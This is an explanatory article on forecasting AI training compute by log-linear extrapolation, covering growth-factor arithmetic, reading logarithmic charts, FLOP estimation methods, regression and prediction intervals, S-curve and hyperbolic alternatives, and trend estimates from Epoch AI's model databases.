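# Log-linear extrapolation of AI compute trends

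## How growth by a constant factor becomes a straight line

Log-linear extrapolation forecasts a quantity that multiplies by about the same factor every year. The forecaster plots past values on a logarithmic scale against time, where such growth forms a straight line, and extends the line to estimate future values. In artificial intelligence, the quantity is usually training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated on 5 November 2026) that training compute for frontier language models, the five largest at any time, has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

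Forecasters extend this line partly because compute has mattered to AI performance and partly because they can count it. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), an early and much-cited analysis of the trend, made both points, observing that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many domains and that operations are much easier to count than new ideas. Under the rule in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecaster examines a quantity's recent growth, investigates the causes, and assumes the growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it can't. Five more years of 5× annual growth would multiply training compute by 5⁵, or 3,125. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same figure, rounded to 3,000, for the largest models of 2030 if the trend continues.

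### The arithmetic

Let C₀ be training compute at some starting date and r the growth factor, the number by which compute multiplies each year. After one year compute is C₀ · r, after two years C₀ · r², and after t years

C(t) = C₀ · rᵗ

A geometric progression is a sequence in which each term is the previous one times a fixed ratio, r. If r is 5 and the first value is 10²⁴ operations, the first five yearly values are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 times 10²⁴. On a chart with a linear scale tall enough for the last value, the first three sit in the bottom 4% of the height, so growth looks flat and then suddenly steep, even though the factor is 5 every year.

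Logarithms remove the illusion. The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must rise to give that number, so the logarithm of 10²⁴ is 24. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition and powers into multiples, which means that taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log₁₀ C(t) = log₁₀ C₀ + t · log₁₀ r

This is the equation of a straight line in t. Its intercept, the height at the starting date, is log₁₀ C₀, and its slope is log₁₀ r. In the example, the logarithms are 24.0, 24.7, 25.4, 26.1 and 26.8, rising by 0.7 each year because log₁₀ 5 is about 0.70. To make a log-linear fit, an analyst takes the logarithm of each model's compute, finds the straight line that passes closest to the points, and raises 10 to the power of the slope to recover r.

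When compute is plotted in base-10 logarithms, the slope is measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. One OOM is a factor of ten, so growth of 5× per year is 0.70 OOM per year. Many writers prefer to give the doubling time. For an annual growth factor r, the doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2 divided by log₁₀ r, or 0.301 divided by the OOM per year.

| Growth factor per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | Where the figure occurs |
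|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | 0.15 | 24 months | Moore's law for computer chips, as OpenAI stated it |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, from Epoch AI |
| 4× | 0.60 | 6 months | Lower end of the interval for frontier language models, from Epoch AI |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Central estimate for frontier language models, from Epoch AI |
| 11.5× | 1.06 | 3.4 months | Largest training runs after 2012, as OpenAI measured them in 2018 |

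Doubling times of 5.2 and 6 months sound nearly alike, but the first means growth of 5× per year and the second 4×. Rounding errors also compound. OpenAI described its 3.4-month doubling time as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which is a fair description, but the more precise figure is 11.5×, and after five years the two rates give totals that differ by a factor of two.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

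On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. The gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ is as tall as the gap between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, although the second covers ten times as many operations. The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, since the square root of ten is about 3.16.

On a logarithmic axis, a factor of two always takes up 0.30 of a tenfold step. If the chart spans ten such steps, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is off by 3% of the chart's height, or six millimetres on a chart twenty centimetres tall. OpenAI later extended its chart back to the perceptron, a learning machine of the 1950s, and the labels on that vertical axis cover eighteen tenfold steps. The same error is less than 2% of that chart's height, so a large dot would cover it, even though it could mean that whoever buys the chips needs two data centres instead of one.

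People can misread logarithmic axes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed 95 students in Vilnius a chart of invented Covid case counts, using a linear axis for some and a logarithmic axis for the rest. One question asked for a value that lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000 on the logarithmic axis. The best answer offered was 300, and the tempting wrong answer was 500. With the linear axis, 86% of students answered correctly, compared with 42% with the logarithmic axis, and computer science students did no better than language students.

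The logarithmic axis did help students recognise the kind of growth, though. When they had to judge which of two earlier outbreaks a third would follow, 96% of those with the logarithmic chart chose correctly, against 60% of those with the linear one. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* hypothesises, plausibly, that this is because exponentials look straight on a logarithmic chart and viewers can extend a straight line by eye. But the axis did not help students put a figure on the growth. When Melnik-Leroy and colleagues asked for a number some days ahead, the logarithmic group guessed too high and the linear group too low. Compute forecasters presumably understand logarithmic axes better than undergraduates do, but their charts reach a much wider audience.

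### Estimating training compute

Each dot on a compute chart represents a number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Older work often uses the petaflop/s-day, the output of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training compute normally includes the run that produced the final model but not the experiments that came before it.

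Developers often don't publish the figure, so analysts reconstruct it, and they have two ways of doing so.

One is to count the operations. A neural network consists of a very large number of connections, each with an adjustable strength, or parameter. When an example passes forward through the network, each connection costs about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes roughly two FLOP per connection. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the strengths. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the backward pass performs two calculations at each layer, one for the layer's own parameters and one for the signal that it hands back to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. Forward and backward together therefore cost three times the forward pass, or six FLOP per connection per example.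 For a large language model of the standard "dense" kind, which uses all of its parameters on every piece of text, this gives

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model trains on. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens comes out at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each token need the active number in place of P.

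The alternative is to work from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually deliver. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. Analysts usually have to assume a value for U, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

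OpenAI's 2018 appendix works both methods on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012 that stands at the start of its chart. The training set held 1.2 million images, and the network went through the set 90 times. One forward pass took 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs. Counting two FLOP per pair and multiplying by three for the forward and backward passes:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

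For the hardware method, AlexNet's creators had reported that training took five to six days on two graphics cards. Each card had a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI took 5.5 days, which is 475,200 seconds, and assumed a utilisation of 0.33:

2 × 475,200 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The two results agree very closely, more so than the 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI printed. OpenAI's printed inputs for the first method multiply to 0.0056, so the discrepancy is probably due to rounding. The close agreement is partly luck, because a utilisation of 0.5 would have raised the second answer by half. Across the five systems for which the appendix shows both calculations, the widest gap is 22 against 31 petaflop/s-days, for a program that searched over network designs. This suggests that OpenAI's estimates were comfortably within the factor of two or three it aimed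 for, at least for systems whose makers had published the details.

Training compute is harder to estimate for recent frontier models because their developers publish less. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals of 3×, 10× and 31× in either direction. On a logarithmic axis where each step is a factor of ten, the error bars extend about half a step, one step and one and a half steps each way. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) is in the least certain grade because its estimate relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Errors like these scatter the points around the trend line, but they change its slope only if the estimates are too high in some years and too low in others.

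Analysts also have to decide which compute to count. This matters legally in the European Union, where the AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risk. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts both methods and asks developers for an estimate accurate to within 30%, which is reasonable because developers have the logs. For models near the threshold, the Commission wants a cumulative total that includes more than the final training run. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and keeps the best 10 as private training data, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes failed experiments whose only use was to inform the researchers. Two careful people could therefore report different totals for the same model without either making a mistake.

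### Data and algorithmic efficiency

Compute is one of three inputs that forecasters commonly track. Another is data, meaning the text, images and other examples that a model learns from. For language models, the usual measure of data is the number of tokens, which does not measure their quality.

Training compute depends on the amount of data, since D appears in the formula above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training datasets grow about 2.5× per year. If compute grows 5× and tokens grow 2.5×, the formula implies that parameters grow 2×. In base-10 logarithms, this becomes 0.70 = 0.40 + 0.30. When quantities multiply, their growth rates in OOM add, which is one reason people in this field like to work in OOM.

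The remaining input, algorithmic efficiency, describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It improves when researchers find better network designs or training procedures. Analysts can't measure it directly, so they infer it by comparing methods, usually in terms of the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some level of performance and a new method needs 3 × 10²³, the gain is 3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain more carefully as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. The gain is a function of compute because it can vary with scale. A new method may save a factor of 3 in a small run and a factor of 10 in a large one, in which case a single number for the gain means little without the scale.

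Forecasters often multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date and call the product effective compute. If compute grew 5× per year and efficiency 3×, effective compute would grow 15×, or about 1.18 OOM per year. Its line would be much steeper than the line for compute alone, but forecasters infer the efficiency gain from comparisons between methods.

### Description, forecast and cause

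A reader who sees a straight line through the dots on a compute chart may conclude that the growth rate has been roughly constant, that it will stay constant, or that something is keeping it constant. Readers can easily slip from one of these beliefs to another, but each needs different evidence.

Anyone with a database of existing models can test the claim about the past by fitting the line and measuring how far the points fall from it. Because the axis is logarithmic, a point that looks close to the line can still be off by a large factor.

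A straight line fitted to past data doesn't guarantee that growth will continue at the same rate. OpenAI wrote in 2018, "Past trends are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue". Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends growth of 4–5× per year as a baseline, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Even close colleagues who agree on past growth can disagree about whether it will continue. In the podcast *AI in 2040*, Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Edelman, its head of data, set out to project Epoch AI's trends forward using what Sevilla calls "the straight line approach to forecasting". Edelman accepted that compute had been growing 5× per year but expected growth to slow within about two years, mainly because developers would stop making their training runs longer.

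Epoch AI notes in a footnote that exponential growth arises when growth is proportional to current value, as it is with investments. In symbols, dC/dt = k · C, whose solution is the geometric progression from earlier with r = eᵏ (for r = 5, k is about 1.61). This restates the constant growth factor in different notation, and explains it only if we also know what holds k fixed. For instance, revenue from each generation of models might pay for a larger next one, but then r stays at 5 only while revenue, or investors' willingness to provide funding, keeps up with costs. Epoch AI traces the growth to more chips, longer training runs and better chips. These three have no common reason to grow at fixed rates, and if one slows, compute stays on its line only if another speeds up enough to compensate.

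## What the mathematics says about extending a fitted line

To extend a line, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth factor and some reason to think the factor will hold. If today's largest model used half as much compute as the forecaster thinks, every later forecast will be too high by the same factor of two. But an error in the growth factor compounds, so the forecast is off by a larger factor each year.

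### Errors in the growth factor compound

Suppose two analysts start from the same compute C₀, but one uses a growth factor of r₁ and the other r₂. After t years the ratio of their projections is

C₀ · r₂ᵗ / (C₀ · r₁ᵗ) = (r₂ / r₁)ᵗ

Starting from the same level, forecasts that assume growth of 4× and 5× per year differ by a factor of 1.25 after one year, 3.1 after five and 9.3 after ten. Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4–5×, so two people who both follow its advice can differ threefold in their forecasts for 2031. Statistical intervals are often wider than this range. For the top language models from mid-2020 to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated growth of 5.0× per year, with an interval of 3.1× to 7.3×. Over five years, compute would grow by a factor of 286 at the low end and about 20,700 at the high end, which is 72 times as much.

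On a logarithmic chart this is easy to miss, since the lines for 4× and 5× separate by only 0.1 OOM per year.

Compute growth varies from year to year, and the total over several years depends on the geometric mean of the yearly factors. A year of 2× followed by a year of 8× gives 16×, the same as two years of 4×. Using the ordinary average of 2 and 8, which is 5, would overestimate the total as 25×. Averaging the logarithms of the factors avoids this error because it gives the geometric mean.

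### Dates are less sensitive than levels

Forecasters often want to know when compute will reach some level. Solving X = rᵗ for the time to grow by a factor X gives

t = log X / log r

A thousandfold rise in compute takes 5.0 years at 4× per year, 4.3 years at 5× and 3.9 years at 6×. Analysts using 4× and 6× therefore disagree about the date by just over a year. If they instead forecast the level of compute 4.3 years from now, the first expects growth of about 380-fold and the second about 2,200-fold. Even the wide interval of 3.1× to 7.3× per year puts the date of a thousandfold rise between 3.5 and 6.1 years away.

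If a forecaster's figure for present compute is wrong by a factor F, the predicted date moves by log F / log r years, where r is the annual growth factor. The same error moves the date further when growth is slower. At 5× per year, a threefold error moves the date by eight months, but at the pace of Moore's law, 1.41× per year, it would move the date by more than three years.

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI capability by "time horizon". A system's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, computed horizons for 80% success under two definitions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the results were 21 minutes and 0.8 minutes. Under an exponential trend, that 26-fold gap moved the predicted date for month-long tasks by only 20 months, from February 2029 to October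 2030. People who work with METR questioned the size of the gap, but the method of converting a gap in level to a difference in dates is the same for a gap of any size.

### Regression on logarithms

A log-linear fit has the form y = a + b·t, where y = log₁₀ C and r = 10ᵇ. Let n be the number of models, t̄ their average release date, and s the typical vertical distance between a model and the line, in OOM. Write S for the sum of (tᵢ − t̄)² over all the models, which measures how widely the dates are spread. The standard error of the slope is then

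SE(b) = s / √S

Suppose an invented dataset has 40 models released evenly over six years, with a slope of 0.70 OOM per year and a scatter s of 0.4 OOM, so that a typical model is off the line by a factor of 2.5. Then S is about 120, SE(b) is 0.037, and the 95% interval for the growth factor runs from about 4.2× to 5.9×. Doubling the number of models would narrow the interval by 29%, and spreading the same 40 models over twelve years would halve it. However, a longer period is also more likely to include a change in the growth rate.

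The uncertainty of the line itself depends on the date. At date t it is

SE(line) = s · √(1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

The last term grows as t moves away from the middle of the data, which gives the confidence band its flared shape. The band covers only the position of the line, though. An individual new model will also have its own scatter around the line, so its prediction interval needs an extra 1 under the root:

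SE(new model) = s · √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S)

For the invented dataset, the 95% ranges are as follows, as factors in either direction.

| Years after the last model | Confidence band for the line | Prediction interval for a new model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 18 |

A chart that shows only the confidence band makes forecasts of individual AI models look several times more precise than they are. Even the prediction interval understates the uncertainty. *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty: random error, the estimated parameters, the choice of statistical model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. The formulas above cover only the first two. They assume that a straight line is the right choice and that growth will continue as before, and people dispute both assumptions.

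**Influential points.** Models near the ends of the dataset have more influence on the slope than those in the middle. In the invented dataset of 40 models, moving a model in the middle up by one OOM does not change the slope. Moving the last model up by the same amount raises the growth factor from 5.0× to 5.3× and the line's value five years later by about two thirds. The newest models also tend to have the least certain compute estimates. OTexts' *Evaluating the regression model*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends reporting results with and without influential outliers.

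The standard errors above assume that each model's residual, its distance from the line, is independent of its neighbours'. This is doubtful for AI models, because several may come from the same data centre, and a year of investor optimism may raise the compute used by a whole generation. If the correlation between neighbouring residuals is 0.5 and falls with distance, 40 models give about as much information as 13 independent ones. The interval for the growth factor then widens from 4.2–5.9× to about 3.7–6.7×.

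### When shocks accumulate

A more serious possibility is that departures from the line don't fade at all. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out the two alternatives while studying the costs of 53 technologies. Ordinary regression assumes

yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ

where μ is the slope and eₜ a random error that affects only one date. In a random walk with drift,

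yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock nₜ stays in every later value. With no noise the two equations describe the same straight line. With noise they give very different forecasts, and Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average for technology costs, especially over short horizons.

The size of the forecast error is easy to derive. Let each yearly shock have standard deviation σ, and suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from m past yearly changes. Over the next h years, h new shocks add a variance of hσ². The estimated drift has a variance of σ²/m, and the forecaster multiplies its error by h, which adds h²σ²/m. The standard error is therefore

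σ · √(h + h²/m)

If σ is 0.2 OOM and the forecaster has six yearly changes, the standard error five years out is 0.61 OOM, or a factor of 4. The regression line in the invented dataset had a standard error of 0.30 OOM at the same horizon, or a factor of 2. The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but regression will make a forecaster overconfident whenever shocks persist.

Nau (2014) explains in *Notes on the random walk model* that a regression line passes through the middle of the data and barely moves when a new point arrives, while a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value. If the newest model is far above the trend, regression predicts a return to the line, while the random walk predicts growth from the new level. The usual estimate of the random walk's drift is sensitive to the choice of start and end dates, because it is the slope between the first and last points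 and ignores those in between. Nau illustrates this with the S&P 500 share index, which grew about 0.56% a month between 1950 and 2009 but stagnated in the 1970s.

Training compute probably has both kinds of error. An overestimate of one model's compute does not carry over to the next model, but a company that built an unusually large data centre this year will still have it next year.

### What a high R² is worth

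Analysts often report R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. A value near 1 does not strongly support the trend, because almost any two series that rise over time will produce one. In an OTexts example, regressing air passenger numbers in Australia on rice production in Guinea gives an R² of 0.958.

A series with no trend can appear to have one when it is regressed on time. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks with no drift, which have no tendency to rise or fall. Regressing them on time gave an R² of around 0.44 regardless of the length of the series, and conventional tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. A standard correction for correlated residuals only partly helped.

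R² is a poor test of whether training compute grows by a constant factor, though a high value can persuade people that it does. R² rises when the same trend covers a longer period, even if the scatter around the line stays the same. In the invented dataset, which covers six years, it is 0.90. With the same slope and scatter over twelve years it would be 0.97, though each model would still be off the line by a typical factor of 2.5. A plot of the residuals against time is much more useful, because any curve in the data shows up there as a bend.

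### A fitted line gives a median

The line passes through the average of the logarithms of compute, and raising 10 to that average doesn't give average compute. For three models trained with 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, the average logarithm is 25, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the middle model. The mean is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because the largest model accounts for most of the total.

If the scatter in the logarithms follows a bell curve, the value read off the line is the median, and the mean is higher by a factor of

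exp((s · ln 10)² / 2)

For a new model five years ahead in the invented dataset, the standard error is 0.5 OOM, which makes the mean 1.9 times the median. The median is the right number for an even-odds guess about a single model, and the mean is the right one for adding up the expected electricity demand of many models.

### How a logistic curve hides in a straight line

So far the growth factor has been uncertain but constant. It may also be falling. The standard example is the logistic curve, an S-shape that describes growth towards a ceiling M:

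dC/dt = k · C · (1 − C/M)

Relative growth, meaning growth divided by current size, is k(1 − C/M). When C is tiny compared with the ceiling M, this is almost exactly k, and the curve is almost exactly exponential. When C reaches 10% of M, relative growth is still 90% of its initial rate. If C initially grows 5× per year, k is 1.61, and the curve develops as follows.

| Share of ceiling reached | Current growth factor per year | Distance below the original line | Time since 10% of ceiling |
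|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9× | 0.00 OOM | 1.5 years earlier |
| 10% | 4.3× | 0.05 OOM | 0 |
| 25% | 3.3× | 0.12 OOM | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 2.2× | 0.30 OOM | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 1.2× | 1.00 OOM | 2.7 years |

Compute takes ln 9 / k, or about 1.4 years, to grow from 10% to 50% of the ceiling. At the halfway point, a model on the curve sits 0.30 OOM below the old straight line. This gap is smaller than the ordinary scatter of 0.4 OOM in the invented dataset, so the bend becomes evident only at about the time the forecast fails. From there, compute can only double before reaching the ceiling, while the line predicts another 125-fold rise in three years.

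Fitting a logistic curve instead of a line doesn't solve this, because early data contain very little information about the ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling using only early and middle observations. Marketing researchers had the same problem with sales of new products. According to *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* (2026), studies going back to 1980 established that partial early data don't determine the parameters of an adoption curve.

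In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) ran 10,000 simulations of logistic growth with a known ceiling, added noise, and fitted a curve to the early part of each. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, a fitting method matched to the noise gave a median estimate of about 0.4 times the true ceiling, and the middle half of its estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55 times the true value. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. With non-linear least squares, a standard method that didn't match the noise, the middle half of the estimates at the 5% cutoff ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling. The matched method's estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout, so a forecaster can estimate the growth rate from early data but can learn almost nothing about the ceiling.

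Other studies put the requirement higher. The rule of thumb in Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, based on some 35,000 simulated fits, assumes data covering at least half the curve. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) refitted the curve for home solar panels while removing the latest months one by one. The estimates were stable only when the data extended past the peak of new installations. It also found a bias in the opposite direction to the one found in an earlier study, perhaps because the methods differed, so forecasters can't apply a standard correction to an early estimate of the ceiling.

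Even a visible bend doesn't prove that a ceiling is near. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's Covid cases up to 29 March 2020, when lockdown had already begun to bend the curve. The model fitted well and gave a 26% probability that the measures would bring cases to a peak and a 74% probability that they would only slow the spread. The peak came around 18 April, after Spain had tightened the lockdown. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with noise-free simulated data, and the possible outcomes still diverged. In their model, the curve can bend because growth is passing from one exponential rate to a slower one. For training compute, such a slowdown seems at least as likely as a true ceiling, and it would appear as a trend break.

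### A sigmoid fitted to AI progress

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of AI models' time horizons against release date and reported an R² of 0.98. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the same 15 leading models and found that the point of fastest growth had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

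That comparison makes the sigmoid look better than it is, because Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm. On the raw scale, a 10% miss on a recent model with a horizon of hours outweighs a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon was seconds, so the sigmoid is in effect fitted to the last few models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they meant to show that exponential forecasts are fragile rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They later published a position paper with a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

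The next model did not follow their curve. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, listed the forecast first among slowdowns that people had called too early. METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it as still showing an exponential increase.

One bad sigmoid fit doesn't show that the exponential is right. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to data from the more recent models: a straight line in log horizon, two curves that bend upwards and one that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but they gave different forecasts for when models would be able to do tasks that take a person 125 years. The average date was July 2032 for the straight line and December 2029 for the quadratic curve, while the levelling curve almost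 never reached that length.

Time horizons have a further problem that training compute does not. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps on the chart. A tenfold rise in FLOP always means ten times as many operations, though how much they improve performance is a separate question.

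If a forecaster can't tell from the data when a trend will end, they might use its age instead. Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule that in complete ignorance one should expect a process to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, the probability that a trend of age A survives another x years is A / (A + x). For AI progress dated from 2019, this gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. For the compute trend since 2020, it gives about a 55% chance of lasting another five years. The result depends heavily on the chosen starting date, and forecasters aren't completely ignorant about compute, since they can look up how many chips and power stations companies are building. The 55% estimate is still useful as a caution against treating continuation as nearly certain.

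### Hyperbolic growth

Growth can also speed up. In exponential growth the relative rate is constant, in logistic growth it falls as the quantity rises, and in hyperbolic growth it rises with the quantity. This could happen if larger AI systems helped their developers build still larger ones. A simple form is

dC/dt = k · C · (C/C₀)^ε

where ε is a small positive number. Setting ε to zero gives back the exponential. Otherwise the solution is

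C(t) = C₀ · (1 − εkt)^(−1/ε)

which becomes infinite at t = 1/(εk). Take an initial rate equivalent to 5× per year and an ε of 0.05. After two years compute has grown 33-fold, compared with 25-fold for the exponential, a difference of 0.13 OOM that would vanish in the scatter. After five years it has grown about 30,000-fold instead of 3,125-fold, and after 12.4 years the formula gives infinity.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so some limit has to take over before the date when the formula reaches infinity. The formula can still describe a period of acceleration, but that date deserves little trust. When *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a curve of this type, the estimated singularity date barely moved from the initial assumption because the data did not constrain it.

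Hyperbolic growth can also look like a straight line on a log scale if the period is short enough. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over long periods found faster-than-exponential improvement, which suggests that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

### Products and sums of trends

Forecasters often build a trend from parts, and the result depends on whether the parts multiply or add. A product of exponentials, such as effective compute, is also exponential. If one factor stops growing, the line becomes less steep but doesn't level off. For example, if compute grows 5× per year and one factor supplies 1.4× of that, compute still grows about 3.6× per year after that factor stops growing.

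A product of S-curves can also look exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for k logistic curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced in time, representing technologies that take off and mature in turn. Before the first midpoint, every technology grows exponentially and the product rises as e^(kx), where x is time. Each time a technology passes its midpoint, its contribution to growth fades and the slope on a logarithmic chart drops by roughly 1/k of its original value. With many technologies the line bends gradually, and it goes flat after the last midpoint. The line stays straight only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones mature. Ge and colleagues fitted two curves, one for the base model and one for the training that teaches it to reason, and put the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026.

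When the parts of a total grow at different fixed rates, the total's growth rate rises over time. Its growth factor each year is the average of the parts' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of that year, and the fastest-growing part keeps gaining share. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a developer's training compute goes to initial training and grows 3× per year, while the other 10% goes to reinforcement learning and grows 10× per year. Total training compute would then grow 3.7× in the first year and about 4.9× in the second.

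| Year | Initial training | Reinforcement learning | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7× |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9× |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9× |
| 4 | 7,290 | 100,000 | 107,290 | 8.6× |

An analyst who fitted a line to the totals for the first two years would get growth of about 4.3× per year and underestimate the year 4 total by a factor of three. By plotting the two series separately, the analyst would see two straight lines and could ask how long the steeper one can last.

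## What databases of AI models show about training compute

Forecasters estimate the growth factor for training compute by fitting lines to databases of past models, most often Epoch AI's. They first have to choose which models to include and when the period begins. For periods since 2010, defensible choices give growth of about 2× to 10× per year, but forecasters mostly use figures between 4× and 5×.

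### Three eras

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952, about three times as many as earlier datasets. Before 2010, compute doubled every 21 months, or grew 1.5× per year, roughly the pace of Moore's law, though this estimate comes from only 19 systems over almost six decades. After researchers turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, growth rose to 4.4× per year (95% interval 3.8× to 5.3×, from 98 systems). Starting the deep learning period in 2012 instead of 2010 changes the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months.

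The third era depends more on interpretation. In late 2015 DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo used far more compute than other systems of its time, and large companies later trained others that used 10 to 100 times as much as their contemporaries. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend line to these large-scale systems. Their training compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3× per year, while that of smaller systems kept doubling about every six months.

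This slower line is the relevant one for forecasting the largest models, but it is also the least certain. It is fitted to 16 systems, which Sevilla and colleagues chose by intuition. They justified the choice afterwards with a threshold on the Z-value, the number of standard deviations by which a system's compute exceeds that of systems from around the same time. Another version, with 19 large systems, gave a doubling time of 10.7 months with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months, so growth could have been nearly 3× per year or slower than Moore's law. They accept that the apparent slowdown may be noise. When they looked only at record-setting systems, growth was equally fast before and after September 2015.

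Fitting separate trends to ordinary and very large systems helped explain why earlier analysts had disagreed. OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months from 15 systems. Alex Lyzhov added seven later ones in 2021 and concluded that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. OpenAI's line was steep because it ran from ordinary systems to the first very large ones, while Lyzhov compared two very large systems.

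### Which models count as the frontier

In 2024 Sevilla and Edu Roldán repeated the exercise for Epoch AI with 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A model was notable if it had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or significant use, or if it achieved the best result on a recognised benchmark. They calculated the intervals below with the bootstrap, which refits the line to many random samples drawn from the data, each with some models repeated and others left out.

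| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable models, newest only | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Frontier models, 2022 definition | 2010 to May 2024 | 3.7× | 3.4–4.0× |
| Frontier models, top 10 at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top 10 after a 2018 break, without two Go programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
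| Top 10 after a 2018 break, with the Go programs | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top 10 language models after a 2020 break | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

The estimate from the newest models was a check on the 2022 result, and Epoch AI took it as a sign that the trend had held, but it is weak evidence. The estimate's interval starts at 1.5× a year, the growth rate before 2010, and is so wide that its two ends would differ by a factor of 30,000 after five years of growth. Two years of new models were too few to tell a continued trend from a sharp slowdown.

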